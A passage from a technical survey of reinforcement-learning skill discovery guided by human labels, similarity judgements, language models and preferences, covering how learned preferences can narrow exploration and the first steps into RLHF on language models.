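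The agent maximises its diversity reward minus λ(Q − ε), where Q is the estimated risk and ε is the acceptable level of risk. The weight λ rises while Q is above ε and falls while Q is below it, much as DOMiNO adjusts its weight on the task reward. The engineer has to choose ε, but does not have to decide how much diversity would make up for a dropped box.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-armed robot with a box on a table, using LSD's diversity reward. They counted a state as unsafe if a joint came too close to its limit or turned too fast, a hand moved faster than 2 metres per second, a contact force on the robot reached 100 newtons, or the box left the area the robot could reach. They counted an episode as unsafe if it contained even one such state.

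Lower values of ε produced a larger share of safe episodes. When the robot ran random sequences of skills for longer than in training, the share declined gradually but stayed above 90%. Skills learned without the constraint were almost never safe when a controller used them to move and turn the box. The controller also learned these tasks faster with the safe skills. Kim, Kwon and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety helped here because it left the controller fewer actions to search through.

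That benefit depends on whether the later tasks need the excluded behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues point out that the method requires users to define their constraints before training, when they have not seen what the agent will do. The limits on force and speed would make sense for most tasks with this robot. The rule that the box must stay within reach suits tasks that involve moving and turning it, but a robot trained under that rule would not learn to throw.

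## Asking people which behaviours differ, not only which are better

Comparisons, desirability scores and safety limits all record how good or bad a behaviour is, but not whether two behaviours are of different kinds. A robot that plays football has to both run and kick the ball, so asking a person which of these is better isn't useful.

Suppose a preference model scores a clip of running 3, a clip of kicking 2 and a clip of lying down 0. A robot trained with HaSD can earn the highest preference reward and a large diversity reward by running in eight directions under eight codes, and neither reward gives it a reason to kick. Raising the score for kicking to 3 would not solve the problem, since eight ways of running could still score as well as four ways of running and four of kicking. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that preference-based methods, including their own, often produce skills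 that people like but that are all versions of running forward.

### Naming the kind of behaviour

Their 2026 method, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), instead asks a person to watch a segment of 25 steps and either name the kind of behaviour in it or mark it as irrelevant. For the football robot, running and kicking are relevant. Sleeping and painting are just as distinct from each other, but they are no use in football, so the person labels both "irrelevant". Hussonnois and colleagues rely on a finding from cognitive psychology that people easily sort what they see into everyday categories.

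A network called the semantic predictor learns to reproduce these labels. For each kind c, it gives every step of a segment a score and adds the scores up to a total Q_c. The probability of the label c is then

P(c) = exp(Q_c) / Σₖ exp(Q_k)

where the sum runs over all the kinds, including the irrelevant one. With only two totals, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

With the predictor alone, the agent could collect reward by repeating the easiest kind of behaviour without learning the others. SRSD therefore reserves part of each skill code for the name of a relevant kind and divides the codes equally among the kinds. With two relevant kinds, half the codes are for running and half for kicking. At every step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the kind named in the code. If a step scores 2 for running, 1 for kicking and 0 for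 irrelevant, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The reward is then −0.4 under a running code and −1.4 under a kicking code, so an agent that runs under a kicking code would earn more by kicking.

The rest of the code varies freely within each kind. SRSD also gives the agent a diversity reward for behaviour that matches the code and an exploration reward for states unlike those it has already visited. These rewards still encourage the running skills to differ from one another. The weight on the relevance reward rises from 0 to 1 as the labels come in.

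### How many questions are wasted

Hussonnois and colleagues prove a proposition about how the number of kinds of behaviour affects how often labels and comparisons are informative. Let |C| be the number of kinds, counting "irrelevant" as one, and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn segment is irrelevant. A label is informative if the segment shows any relevant kind, which happens with probability 1 − p whatever the value of |C|.

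For comparisons, the result depends on an assumption about how people are questioned. Comparisons alone cannot identify several kinds, so the proof assumes that someone first picks one relevant kind, say kicking, and then asks for a preference between two independently drawn segments with kicking in mind. The answer counts as informative only if the first segment shows kicking and the second shows something else. If all the relevant kinds are equally likely, the probability of an informative comparison is

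(1 − p)/(|C| − 1) × [1 − (1 − p)/(|C| − 1)]

which falls roughly in proportion to 1/|C|. The table shows what this means for 400 questions if half of all segments are irrelevant.

| Relevant kinds | Chance that a comparison is informative | Informative comparisons | Informative labels | Labels per kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 75 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 11% | 44 | 200 | 50 |
| 8 | 6% | 23 | 200 | 25 |
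| 16 | 3% | 12 | 200 | 12 or 13 |

The proposition concerns wasted questions, not the total number of labels an agent needs. A longer list of kinds still leaves fewer labels for each, as the last column shows. The proof also somewhat understates how often comparisons are informative. It counts a choice between two kicks as uninformative, although the answer could show which kick is better, and it leaves out pairs in which only the second segment shows a kick. Including those pairs would double the chance of an informative comparison, but the chance would still fall as the number of kinds grew.

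In practice, p can matter as much as |C|. When the program drew segments at random in the locomotion tests, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% of those for a one-legged hopper named a relevant kind. SRSD therefore uses its predictor to sort the segments first. It discards those that look irrelevant and shows the person up to the same number from each remaining group. This raised the share of relevant labels above half for every robot tested, and to 79% for a two-legged walker.

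### SRSD with up to 16 kinds

In all but one of the tests, a program produced the labels from hand-written reward formulas, with some randomness to imitate a person. The clearest comparison with HaSD used a circular room where each relevant kind of behaviour was travelling to one marked sector. Hussonnois and colleagues made versions with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 sectors, adapted HaSD to learn several preferences at once, and gave each method 1,400 answers. They sampled 1,000 skills from each trained agent. HaSD's coverage was much worse with four or more sectors, while SRSD's skills reached all the sectors more evenly.

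This agrees with the proposition, but sectors are easy to label because they don't overlap and the agent can reach each one by walking in one direction. The list of kinds was also complete from the start. Football is harder to label because a player may run and kick in the same second, and SRSD accepts only one label per segment.

Hussonnois and colleagues also trained four simulated bodies from a standard locomotion benchmark. They defined the relevant kinds of behaviour as the benchmark's test tasks, such as running backwards or hopping, so the labels contained information about the tests. It is therefore unsurprising that SRSD beat methods that lacked this information, and HaSD is the more useful comparison. After 96,000 further steps of training on a task's true reward, SRSD was significantly more likely than HaSD to score higher on a randomly chosen task. Without the extra training,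 its lead over HaSD was too small to be reliable.

The cheetah learned to do a backflip, among other skills, which is the kind of motion that DoDont and FoG were meant to prevent. Rating behaviours on a single scale from bad to good would give flipping the same score for every purpose, whereas labelling it only distinguishes it from running.

Reducing the number of labels to 400, 100 or 40 lowered the scores of skills tested without further training. Even with 40 labels, SRSD did better than ComSD, an unguided method with similar rewards for diversity and exploration. Randomly changing 10% of the labels did modest harm, but errors in more than half badly damaged the skills until the agent received extra training.

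In the test with human judgements, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels for the room with four sectors, in 12 sessions of a minute and a half, or about 20 minutes in all. Each label took roughly 2.7 seconds, almost the same as a comparison in HaSD. Labels therefore seem to save time because they are informative more often, not because they are quicker to give. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, although the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. One reason was that people often accepted a path that ended just outside a sector, which the formula rejected. Since simulated labels differed this often from the designers' own judgements about circles on a map, they are likely to be a poorer guide to how people would judge a kick.

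### Learning the measure of difference itself

Labelling requires someone to recognise a kind of behaviour and name it. People can also say that two behaviours are similar without naming either, and a program can learn a measure of difference from their answers. CDP's hidden layer also provided a measure of difference, but one learned from judgements about which clips were better. *SIRL* (2023) learns from judgements of similarity. In one example, two paths of a robot carrying a cup count as similar because both stay far from a laptop and hold the cup on its side, even though they pass through very different states.

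In October 2023, two groups independently published ways to use such judgements in *quality-diversity* search, which stores policies in an archive, a grid whose cells each stand for one combination of features. For the robot in the hall, the features could be its final x and y positions, so each cell would be a patch of floor. The program randomly changes stored policies, runs the new ones and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is occupied, the better policy stays. Each cell holds a separate policy, so there is no shared network and no skill code.

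An engineer normally writes the list of features, called the *descriptor*. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) learn it instead in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. In their method, DivHF, a person looks at three behaviours and picks the two that are most alike and the two that differ most. They chose three because with two the person would have to score their similarity numerically, and more than three would take longer to judge.

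A network turns each behaviour into a short list of numbers, and the program measures how similar two lists are. Suppose the person finds behaviours 1 and 2 most alike and 1 and 3 most different. The network's predicted probability of that judgement is

P = exp(λ·sim₁₂) / (exp(λ·sim₁₂) + exp(λ·sim₁₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with similarity in place of reward. The constant λ sets how sharply the predicted probability responds to the difference between the two similarities. With λ = 2 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability is 73%. Training moves similar behaviours together and different ones apart. The descriptor does not encode which behaviours are good, and each cell keeps the policy with the highest score on a separate performance measure.

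Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, ask a simpler question: is behaviour 2 or behaviour 3 more like behaviour 1? If the answer is 2, training minimises

max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃)

where D is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once behaviour 3 is at least 1 unit further away than behaviour 2.

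Their method, QDHF, also collects human judgements in several rounds. Early policies behave almost at random, so a descriptor learned from them may be a poor fit for later, more competent behaviour. QDHF updates the descriptor at the start and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, using a quarter of the judgements each time, and re-sorts the archive after each update.

### What the learned archives kept

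Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a simulated arm with ten joints and on a small wheeled robot in a maze. The simulated judge measured similarity by the final position of the arm's tip or of the robot, and gave 1,000 judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze. They then divided the true positions into a grid and counted how many cells the policies filled. They compared QDHF with AURORA, which compresses recordings of behaviour into a descriptor without human judgements. The figures are percentages of grid cells filled, and the AURORA row gives the best of its four versions in each column.

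| Descriptor | Arm: whole search | Arm: final archive | Maze: whole search | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| QDHF, learned once at the start | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| AURORA | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |

Over the whole search, QDHF found almost as many positions as a program that was given the true positions. But in the maze, its final archive contained only about half of the positions it had found. The learned descriptor can place policies that end in different positions in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one policy per cell. An error in the measure of difference can therefore delete behaviours that the search has already found. Saving every policy separately from the archive would prevent this loss, but it would take more storage and leave the collection unsorted.

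The maze task was also favourable because QDHF's inputs included the robot's x and y coordinates at every step, and so already contained the right feature. QDHF tolerated some errors in the judgements. For the arm, reversing 5% of them made little difference, and QDHF still did better than AURORA with 20% reversed.

DivHF's task was harder with four simulated walking bodies. The simulated judge compared how much of the time each foot touched the ground, which DivHF had to infer from recordings of whole movements. Wang and colleagues used 25,000 sets of three behaviours, then measured how often the learned descriptor ranked all three pairs in a new set correctly. Random guessing would do this one time in six. DivHF was correct 72% of the time on Ant, 66% on a walker, 56% on the half-cheetah and 31% on a humanoid. A descriptor learned without judgements was correct between 17% and 37% of the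 time.

Better agreement with the judge did not always produce a better archive. Wang and colleagues scored each archive by adding up the performance of the best policy in every cell of the true grid. On the half-cheetah, a simpler version of DivHF ranked only 35% of the sets correctly, yet its archive scored 60% higher than the full method's. Archives built with the true descriptor scored about two and a half times as high as DivHF's on average, so the learned measure still missed much of the variety the judge cared about.

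Wang and colleagues report that DivHF ranked behaviours more accurately than QDHF on all four bodies and produced a better archive on three. However, their version of QDHF differed from DivHF only in its loss formula. It used judgements collected before the search and left out the repeated updates, which had produced QDHF's largest gains on the arm.

The number of questions is a practical obstacle. At 2.6 seconds each, as in HaSD's comparisons, 25,000 questions would take one person 18 hours, and judging three videos at a time would probably take longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Only Ding and colleagues' work on pictures used judgements from real people. They used a model trained on human judgements of similarity to vary the output of an image generator, then asked 50 people about each of 100 prompts. QDHF's pictures seemed more varied in 67% of the answers, and the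 ordinary generator's in 25%. This is good evidence that a learned measure can match what people see in pictures, but neither group tested whether it can do so for behaviour.

### Letting a language model supply the distance

Using a language model to measure how behaviours differ can avoid the need to ask people thousands of questions. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to describe each state in a sentence. Another network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the *language distance* between two states is 1 minus the similarity of their lists, so states with identical descriptions are at distance zero. The method, LGSD, keeps the reward formula of LSD and METRA but allows φ to change in one step by no more than the language distance between the states before and after that step. The agent therefore gets reward only for changes that alter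 the description.

A user can steer the agent by telling the language model what to describe. To keep a simulated ant in the north, Rho and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the ant's position if it was north of the starting point, and otherwise to write only that it was in the southern area. Every southern position then had the same description, so the ant earned reward for moving around in the north, where the description changed, but not in the south. The skills it learned kept it almost entirely in the northern half of the floor.

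A robot arm that started far from a cube needed two instructions. GPT-4 output the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then the cube's position. This encouraged the arm to approach the cube first and then push it. Its skills moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the best of five unguided methods.

In both cases the prompt already contained the rule about what mattered, and a few lines of code could have produced the same sentences. The unguided methods received every state variable and no hint that the cube was important. The result shows that language distance can turn such a rule into varied skills, but not that GPT-4's understanding of behaviour improved them. The prompt relied more on that understanding in an example with four objects on a table. When it asked about edible objects, the arm learned to move the banana and the tinned meat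 and left the others alone.

LGSD compares single states, so it cannot reward the difference between knocking on a door twice and knocking three times. Both behaviours pass through states with the same descriptions. Rho and colleagues suggested describing whole trajectories and using models that can process images. They did this in their 2026 work on skills learned through games, to measure variety after training. A vision-language model captioned a video of each skill, and the researchers averaged the distances between captions. Skills learned through games scored about twice as high as those of the best unguided method on an ant and a humanoid robot, and 28% higher on a robot arm.

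Other recent work takes the kinds of behaviour from recordings. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, arrange a set of reference motions in a space where each motion forms its own cluster, then have the agent look for skills in that space. They argue that a body with many joints has far too many possible movements for an agent to find the few meaningful ones without such help. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (2025) cuts expert demonstrations into segments, using changes in the gripper's state to find where one skill ends and the next begins. A vision-language model then names each segment, for example "grasp" or "place". People don't have to label the segments, but the names can only describe what the experts did.

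### Kinds nobody names and differences nobody notices

In the human trial of SRSD, people could add categories they had not planned, up to a fixed maximum, using a button on the labelling screen. A person who saw the football robot head the ball could have added "heading". That works only if the agent produces a header and the person sees it. If the first headers look like falls and the person marks them as irrelevant, the predictor will sort later headers into the irrelevant group, and SRSD will discard them before anyone can reconsider. Meanwhile, the relevance reward will push the agent towards the categories already on the list. Hussonnois and colleagues accept that SRSD learns only skills that mean something to people, and consider this desirable for an agent that should behave as people want.

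When people judge how similar behaviours are, nobody has to list the possible behaviours in advance. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), an earlier study of robot swarms, used these judgements to guide a search for new behaviours and grouped the results only afterwards. The groups can therefore include behaviours that nobody had named when the search began.

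Behaviours can be similar in one respect and different in another, and the question usually doesn't specify which respect matters. One person might group a fast run with a slow run, while another might group it with a fast crawl. If a program combines their answers into one descriptor, it may represent neither view well, and Wang and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses the problem for images by naming an aspect and asking which of three pictures differs most in that aspect. For behaviour, one could similarly ask about speed, posture and use of the legs in turn. But someone has to think of the aspects, and any aspect left off the list may go unmeasured, just as a missing kind does.

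Some differences are also invisible in a video. Two gaits can look the same even though one puts most of the load on the front motors and the other on the rear motors, and that difference determines which gait still works after a motor fails. The simulated judge in DivHF's tests compared foot contacts because variety in how a robot uses its feet helps it recover from damage. A person watching the same robots might pay more attention to speed or posture. The archive would then fill up with differences in those traits and could lose the ones that help with recovery.

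A language model has the same blind spot if neither the description nor the caption mentions the motors. People can at least check whether the model's judgements of variety match their own. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model as the judge in a search for varied texts, then had people rate the finished texts and assign them to categories. It scored each set by adding up the average human rating in each category people found, so a set that only the model judged to be varied would score badly.

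That check finds only variety that people cannot see. To find variety that the method has lost, researchers would have to measure a difference that the judge ignored, such as the load on each motor in a test where the judge looked only at speed. In the robot tests of SRSD, DivHF, QDHF and LGSD, the main measures of success were instead based on the goals or differences that the simulated judge or the prompt had specified.

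## How learned preferences can close off exploration

An agent can also lose a behaviour that nobody has judged, unlike the football robot's first headers, which a person sees before dismissing. If the preference model gives an area a low estimate, the agent avoids it, and nobody sees the clips that would prove the estimate wrong.

### How the loop works

The problem is a loop with four steps:

1. People judge only behaviour that the agent has already shown.
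2. The preference model extrapolates from those judgements to everything else.
3. Its estimates determine where the agent explores.
4. The agent collects little data from areas with low estimates, so people get few chances to correct them.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) call this the preference exploration problem in *PB²*, which studies agents that learn a single task from comparisons. An agent that follows its current reward model tends to produce clips that look alike, so each new answer adds less information. CDP runs the same risk because it samples more clips from areas with high estimates. Hussonnois and colleagues chose this approach because they thought it might be unrealistic to assume that the agent could explore every state.

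If the estimated reward for an area is too high, the agent visits it, people judge the clips, and their answers bring the estimate down. If the estimate is too low, the agent stays away and collects no new data that could correct it. The errors that remain after a long training run are therefore mostly underestimates.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small example in a grid world where some cells contain tomatoes. The method, PBRR, compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which visits only three of the tomato cells. When PBRR used the standard loss for preference learning, it estimated very high rewards for the steps the reference policy took. The agent copied those steps and did not explore the tomatoes on the right-hand side of the grid. If the preferences are consistent, widening the reward gap between preferred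 and rejected behaviour always reduces the standard loss, so nothing limits how high the estimates for familiar behaviour can rise.

### When people really did reject the area

An area without skills is sometimes the right result. If people watched clips of the robot in the kitchen and consistently preferred other clips, the low estimate reflects their judgement, and the agent should stay out. If nobody has seen a clip from the kitchen, the low estimate is only an extrapolation. A map of the finished skills looks the same in both cases, and CDP's threshold treats them the same way because it depends only on the estimate, not on how many judgements support it. An engineer would have to count the judged clips from each area to tell the two cases apart.

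A preference model can be wrong about a place even when people's answers were all correct. Suppose people saw the robot in the kitchen only early in training, when it kept falling over. They meant to reject the falls, but each comparison covers a whole segment, so the model may give the kitchen itself a low estimate. The agent then avoids the kitchen even after it has learned to walk.

### How long a correction takes

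Suppose a hall has two areas, A and B. The preference model estimates the value of A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, but B's true value is 0.9. With a region threshold of 0.5, the preferred region includes A and excludes B.

The agent still visits B occasionally because its actions are partly random. If it visits B in 5% of episodes, and correcting the model's estimate takes 20 visits, the correction takes about 20/0.05 = 400 episodes. At 1%, the correction takes about 2,000 episodes, and the estimate stays wrong if the agent stops visiting B altogether.

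The agent will probably stray less often as it gets better at staying in A. If it starts by straying into B in 5% of episodes and that rate halves every 100 episodes, it visits B an average of 5 times in the first 100 episodes, 2.5 times in the next 100 and 1.25 times in the 100 after that. The expected total never exceeds 10, however long training lasts. Early episodes therefore produce many more visits to B than the same number of episodes added at the end.

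These figures also assume that someone judges every visit. If the program draws both clips in a comparison at random, and 5% of the stored clips show B and the rest show A, only 9.5% of comparisons will pair a clip of A with a clip of B. Obtaining 20 such comparisons would take about 210 questions, or about 1,000 if only 1% of the clips show B.

### Why a novelty bonus does not protect the finished skills

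CDP's exploration reward works against the loop because it includes a novelty term that is larger in states the agent has seldom visited. Suppose 99% of the agent's visits are to A and 1% are to B. The novelty term, which is minus the natural logarithm of an area's share of visits, is then 0.01 in A and 4.6 in B. This difference outweighs the preference gap of 0.2, so the total reward is 0.61 in A and 5.0 in B, and the agent goes to B.

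The novelty term shrinks as the agent visits B more often. The two totals are equal when B receives about 45% of the visits. If the agent visits one area per episode, at that rate it would make 20 visits to B in about 44 episodes instead of 400.

However, CDP's match term also rewards each skill for staying near its assigned patch. If that patch is centred in A, B lies 4 units away and the bell curve has a width of 1, the term subtracts 8 from B's total. Going to B would then be worthwhile only if B received fewer than about one in 3,600 of the skill's visits. The novelty term still prevents the agent from abandoning B completely, but the correction could take longer than training lasts.

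Even a strong novelty bonus protects only the exploration stage. CDP trains its final skills to reach patches inside the estimated region. If the estimate for B is still 0.4 after the last update, no patch lies in B and CDP trains no skill to go there, even if the agent has crossed B thousands of times. Visits do not change the estimate unless someone judges them, so further exploration helps little once the questions have run out. One safeguard would be to save some questions for the end and ask about well-visited states just below the threshold, especially those with few judgements.

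### A good area behind a strip scored zero

Methods that multiply the diversity reward by a desirability score can leave an area unexplored even when every score is correct. Suppose a corridor has ten steps of clear floor, then four steps of broken glass, and leads to a room where a robot can take another twenty steps. The clear floor and the room score 1, and the glass scores 0. If the diversity reward is 1 per step, a robot that walks all the way receives 10 + 0 + 20 = 30, while one that stops at the glass receives 10.

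The best policy therefore crosses the glass if the episode is long enough. But a robot that has never reached the room has no evidence of the extra 20. It earns nothing on the glass whether it moves forwards, backwards or not at all, so it has to cross by luck. If each step on the glass is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, one entry in five reaches the room. For a strip of 19 steps, it is one in twenty. The robot can earn more by staying on the clear floor, so it learns to enter the strip less often and may never reach the room, even though people rejected only the glass.

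A score of 0.1 would give the robot a small reward for each step forward, or 0.4 for the whole crossing. This is consistent with the wider coverage that Yang and colleagues' four-legged robot achieved with that score. With a weighted sum such as HaSD's, a preference reward of 0 leaves the diversity reward on the strip unchanged. However, a penalty larger than the diversity reward would deter the robot more than a score of 0 does.

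In Ant Hole, *COLLIE*'s skills showed a related effect, missing the ground behind holes that the ant could have walked around. *COLLIE* attributes these "dead zones" to METRA's reward. A skill whose code points north walks around the northern hole and then continues north. Moving sideways to get behind the hole earns no reward because it is not movement in the code's direction. An unguided skill can reach the ground behind the hole by walking straight through, because nothing steers it away from the hole.

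The dead zones remained when the developers lengthened the skill codes from two numbers to four, which suggests that lack of room in the codes was not the cause. *COLLIE* notes that METRA has no separate reward for visiting unfamiliar states, and suggests adding one.

### Exploring before asking for feedback

The simplest remedy is to let the agent explore before its preference model produces any estimates. HaSD does this in its first phase. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used the idea earlier to teach agents single tasks.

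For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE rewards the agent with the logarithm of the distance from its current state to one of the nearest states in its memory. A distance of 2 units gives a reward of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.1 units gives −2.3. The agent therefore moves towards states unlike those it has already visited. After this phase, PEBBLE starts asking people for their preferences and trains the agent only on the reward learned from their answers.

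Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with and without this phase, using 1,400 comparisons. With the phase, the robot learned to walk sooner and reached a higher final return. Adding the phase to an earlier preference-based method also improved that method's results on the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. The preferences in these tests came from a hand-written formula. In separate tests, the researchers gave the preferences themselves and taught a hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons.

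In the two-area example, this phase could show people B before the model learns to underrate it. The phase would not help if the agent could not reach B in 10,000 steps, or if B looked bad only because the agent was still unskilled. PEBBLE's tests measured how well the agent performed one task, so they do not show whether early exploration prevents a set of skills from losing a good area.

*COLLIE* gives a better indication of the effect on coverage because it phases in its guidance. All scores start at 1, so the agent initially learns as it would with METRA. The scores then move gradually to their learned values over the first fifth of training. Compared with full guidance from the start, phasing it in raised safe coverage from 992 to 1,149 in Ant Hole, from 1,121 to 1,333 in Ant North and from 320 to 362 in Ant Range. Coverage rose in all three cases, but each gain is smaller than the standard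 deviation between runs with full guidance from the start.

### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

A program can also train several preference models and send the agent where they disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RUNE. It trains three networks on the same answers, each with different random starting values, and pays the agent

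r = mean of the three estimates + b × their standard deviation

where b sets the size of the bonus and shrinks during training. Suppose the networks estimate B at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and A at 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.05. With b = 1, B is worth 0.7 and A is worth 0.65, so the agent goes to B. Once b falls below 0.8, A is worth more again, whether or not anyone has judged B in the meantime.

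Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks, using a formula instead of a person to make the comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, success at opening a drawer rose from 94% to 99%. Success at unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80%, although results varied widely across the five runs. RUNE also learned faster than methods that rewarded unfamiliar states without using the preference model.

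These results show that the bonus helps an agent learn a task, but not that it prevents narrowing. An arm that always opens the drawer in the same way has a success rate of 100%, even if it can no longer open it any other way.

The bonus also depends on the networks giving different estimates where they lack data. If all three estimates for B are close to 0.4, their standard deviation is near zero and the agent has no extra reason to go there. Driss and colleagues gave each of several agents its own reward network in a navigation task, and found that the networks' estimates became very similar and the agents' paths overlapped. On their benchmark tasks, this arrangement performed much like a method that does not represent uncertainty.

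Their own method, PB², instead trains several agents on one shared reward model and adds a DIAYN-type bonus for reaching states that reveal which agent is acting. In the navigation task, the agents together covered a wider area, including places near the edge of the area the reward model scored highly. The comparison supports rewarding diversity explicitly rather than relying on differences between networks, although all the feedback was simulated.

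PB² only partly escapes the loop, because the model's mistaken estimate of B still affects whether anyone sees more of it. One agent, the reference agent, follows only the learned reward. Each of the others receives the diversity bonus only while its estimated return is at least a set fraction of the reference agent's. If the reference agent's estimated return is 0.6 in A and the fraction is 90%, an agent in B needs 0.54 but gets only 0.4, so it loses its bonus and trains on the learned reward alone. With a fraction of 60%, it needs only 0.36, so it keeps the bonus and could continue exploring B.

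*SENIOR* (2025) uses a different bonus, which divides a state's density in the judged clips by its density in the agent's recent experience. A state with densities of 0.10 and 0.02 has a ratio of 5, while one with densities of 0.001 and 0.01 has a ratio of 0.1. The bonus can bring the agent back to familiar states it has rarely visited lately, but states that people have hardly judged receive almost no bonus.

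### Choosing better questions

A visit to B corrects nothing until someone judges it, so the choice of questions matters. *COLLIE* compares its own rule, which favours segments unlike those already labelled, with random selection and with asking about the states whose labels are most uncertain. The table gives the average safe coverage over several runs.

| How the program chose segments | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
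|---|---|---|---|
| Far from labelled states | 1,149 | 1,333 | 330 |
| At random | 634 | 1,258 | 41 |
| Most uncertain label | 1,034 | 1,059 | −80 |

Asking about the most uncertain states did worse than random selection in two of the three tasks. *COLLIE* attributes this to such questions refining the boundary between good and bad areas while neglecting unlabelled parts of the floor. The results favour spreading questions widely, but part of the gain in safe coverage may come from keeping the ant out of bad areas rather than from recovering good ones. *COLLIE*'s rule also selects only from recorded behaviour, so it cannot choose questions about areas the agent has never entered.

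*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness of choosing questions by disagreement. Suppose several reward models estimate how much better the first segment is than the second, and their estimates all fall within 0.5 of their average. If the average is 0, their predicted chance that a person will choose the first segment ranges from 38% to 62%. If the average is 3, the range is only 92% to 97%. Disagreement is therefore greatest for pairs of nearly equal value, which often show similar behaviour.

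Pairs of similar clips are also difficult for people to judge. When Mu and colleagues asked people to compare videos of simulated robots, the answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in return between the two videos shrank. A loop that makes the agent's clips more alike can therefore make the answers less reliable.

S-EPOA first learns a set of skills without a task reward, then asks a judge to compare segments from different skills. It favours pairs with a large gap in estimated return and some disagreement between the reward models. In the experiments, the judge was simulated and answered at random when two segments had almost the same return. On the cheetah task, the judge could tell the segments apart in 48% of S-EPOA's questions, compared with 33% when pairs were chosen by disagreement alone. On the walker task, the figures were 46% and 24%, but on two tasks for a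 four-legged robot the gain was at most four percentage points.

The agent also achieved higher returns on most tasks. But S-EPOA uses its skills to learn one task, and the agent practises whichever skill has the highest estimated return. The tests did not measure whether the agent retained its other skills.

The rule for choosing questions could even leave out B. Comparing A with an area estimated at 0 gives a gap of 0.6, while comparing A with B gives a gap of only 0.2. Unless the models' predictions about B differ widely, the program will choose the first comparison, although it can already predict the answer.

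### Starting with optimistic estimates

An agent could also treat an area as promising until someone shows otherwise, as PBRR does in the tomato grid. PBRR starts with an imperfect reward function and changes its reward estimates, mainly by lowering them, only where the current ranking contradicts a person's choice. The estimates for the remaining tomato cells can then stay high enough to attract the agent. PBRR performed substantially better with this rule than with the standard loss.

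In the two-area example, an optimistic model might start its estimate for B at 1 instead of 0.4. The agent would visit B, and people's judgements would bring the estimate down to 0.9, which still passes the threshold. An area truly worth 0.1 would also start at 1, so the agent would have to visit it too before its estimate fell.

This drawback is acceptable in a grid of tomatoes, but a cooking robot with optimistic estimates might try moving its knife towards the cook. Bonuses for novelty and disagreement carry the same risk, because they also lead the agent into situations where people have given little guidance.

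*UBP2* (2026) applies optimism when the agent plans its next actions. It trains several models each of the reward, the environment's responses and the value of later states, then favours plans with a high expected return or high uncertainty. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than planners without this optimism. For its questions, it favours segments with both high estimated reward and high uncertainty, so it would select segments from an area like B only if their uncertainty made up for their low estimated reward.

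### Which remedies have faced a test of narrowing

| Remedy | What the tests measured | Evidence on narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration before feedback (PEBBLE) | Return and success on a task | None |
| Gradual guidance (*COLLIE*) | Safe coverage | Indirect |
| Bonus for disagreement (RUNE) | Return and success on a task | None |
| Several distinct agents (PB²) | Task performance and the agents' paths | Some |
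| Questions far from labelled states (*COLLIE*) | Safe coverage | Indirect |
| Questions based on skills (S-EPOA) | Task return and how often the judge could tell clips apart | None |
| Optimistic updates (PBRR) | Task performance, with an analysis of where the agent went | Some |
| Optimistic planning (*UBP2*) | How soon the agent succeeded | None |

The tests of PB² and PBRR are the most relevant because both examine where the agent goes when its reward model is incomplete. But both methods train agents to do one task well, so their results do not show whether a set of skills would still cover a good area that people had not yet judged.

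A direct test would include a good area that the preference model initially underrates, and would record how many visits to that area and questions to the judge it takes before the finished skills go there. It would also include a second area that the judge has seen and rejected. If the finished skills went to both areas, the method would have weakened the preference guidance without solving the problem.

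## Loss of variety in language models trained on human preferences

Language models provide more evidence on narrowing than simulated robots do. Their developers often use preferences from real people, and researchers can measure the remaining variety by asking a model the same question many times. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its state and the next *token* (a word or part of a word) as its action.

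Training usually starts with a *base model*, which learns to predict text from a very large collection. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher on it.

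### The penalised objective and its optimum

If reward were all that counted, the model would do best by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given question, training aims to

maximise E[r(y)] − τ·KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the original model and π is the new one. The penalty KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers the original seldom gave. The number τ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy is

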